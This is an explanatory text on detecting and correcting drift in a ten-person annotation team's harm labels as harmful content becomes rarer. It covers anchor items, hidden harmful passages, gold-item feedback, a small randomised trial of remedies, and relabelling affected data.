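If the harmful share of a ten-person annotation team's queue falls from 50% to 5% in a year, the team should start by measuring the drift with two sets of replies that the policy's writers have already judged. The first is 200 borderline anchor items that the annotators labelled before the decline and now label again. The second is a set of long replies that each hide one clearly harmful passage. The team needs both sets because annotators can become stricter about borderline replies and also miss more of the harmful passages they have to search for.

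The team should keep these feedback sets apart from its gold items, since a reply can't be used to measure drift once annotators have had feedback on it. Epping and colleagues similarly recommend keeping one set at the queue's own prevalence for monitoring and choosing the prevalence of a separate feedback set to counter people's biases.

If annotators flag more of the borderline anchors than before, and neither a policy change nor better knowledge of the policy explains the increase, their category of harm has probably widened. The team could then put a reference example beside each reply and add a few very severe replies without feedback. It should avoid bursts of harmful items with feedback. It should also be careful with gold items if harm is as common among them as in the queue, because they could lead annotators to miss real harm.

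If annotators flag fewer anchors than before or overlook the hidden passages, the team should give them feedback on a balanced set of gold items that includes every type of harm they are missing. Where several people label each reply, asking them for probabilities would also help. If the anchors and the hidden passages give opposite results, the team could have annotators first search long replies for suspicious passages and then judge each passage against a reference.

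If neither set shows a shift, the team should leave the task unchanged and repeat the check later. With only 200 anchors, though, the team could easily miss a shift of five points.

The team should try any remedy on five annotators chosen at random while the other five continue as usual. If each person judges the same 40 anchors before and after the trial, each group produces 200 pairs of labels. If about a quarter of labels change even without a remedy, the difference between the groups in the share of changed labels has a margin of error of about 10 percentage points, and more if individuals drift by very different amounts. A trial this small can detect a large effect, but not a slight difference between two remedies. The team should measure misses and false alarms separately, because a remedy for one can overcorrect and cause the other.

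Stopping the drift won't fix the labels that annotators produced while their standard was moving. If those annotators gave probabilities, the team can correct the probabilities using gold items from the same period. If they answered only yes or no, the team should have the borderline replies labelled again before using them to train a classifier.
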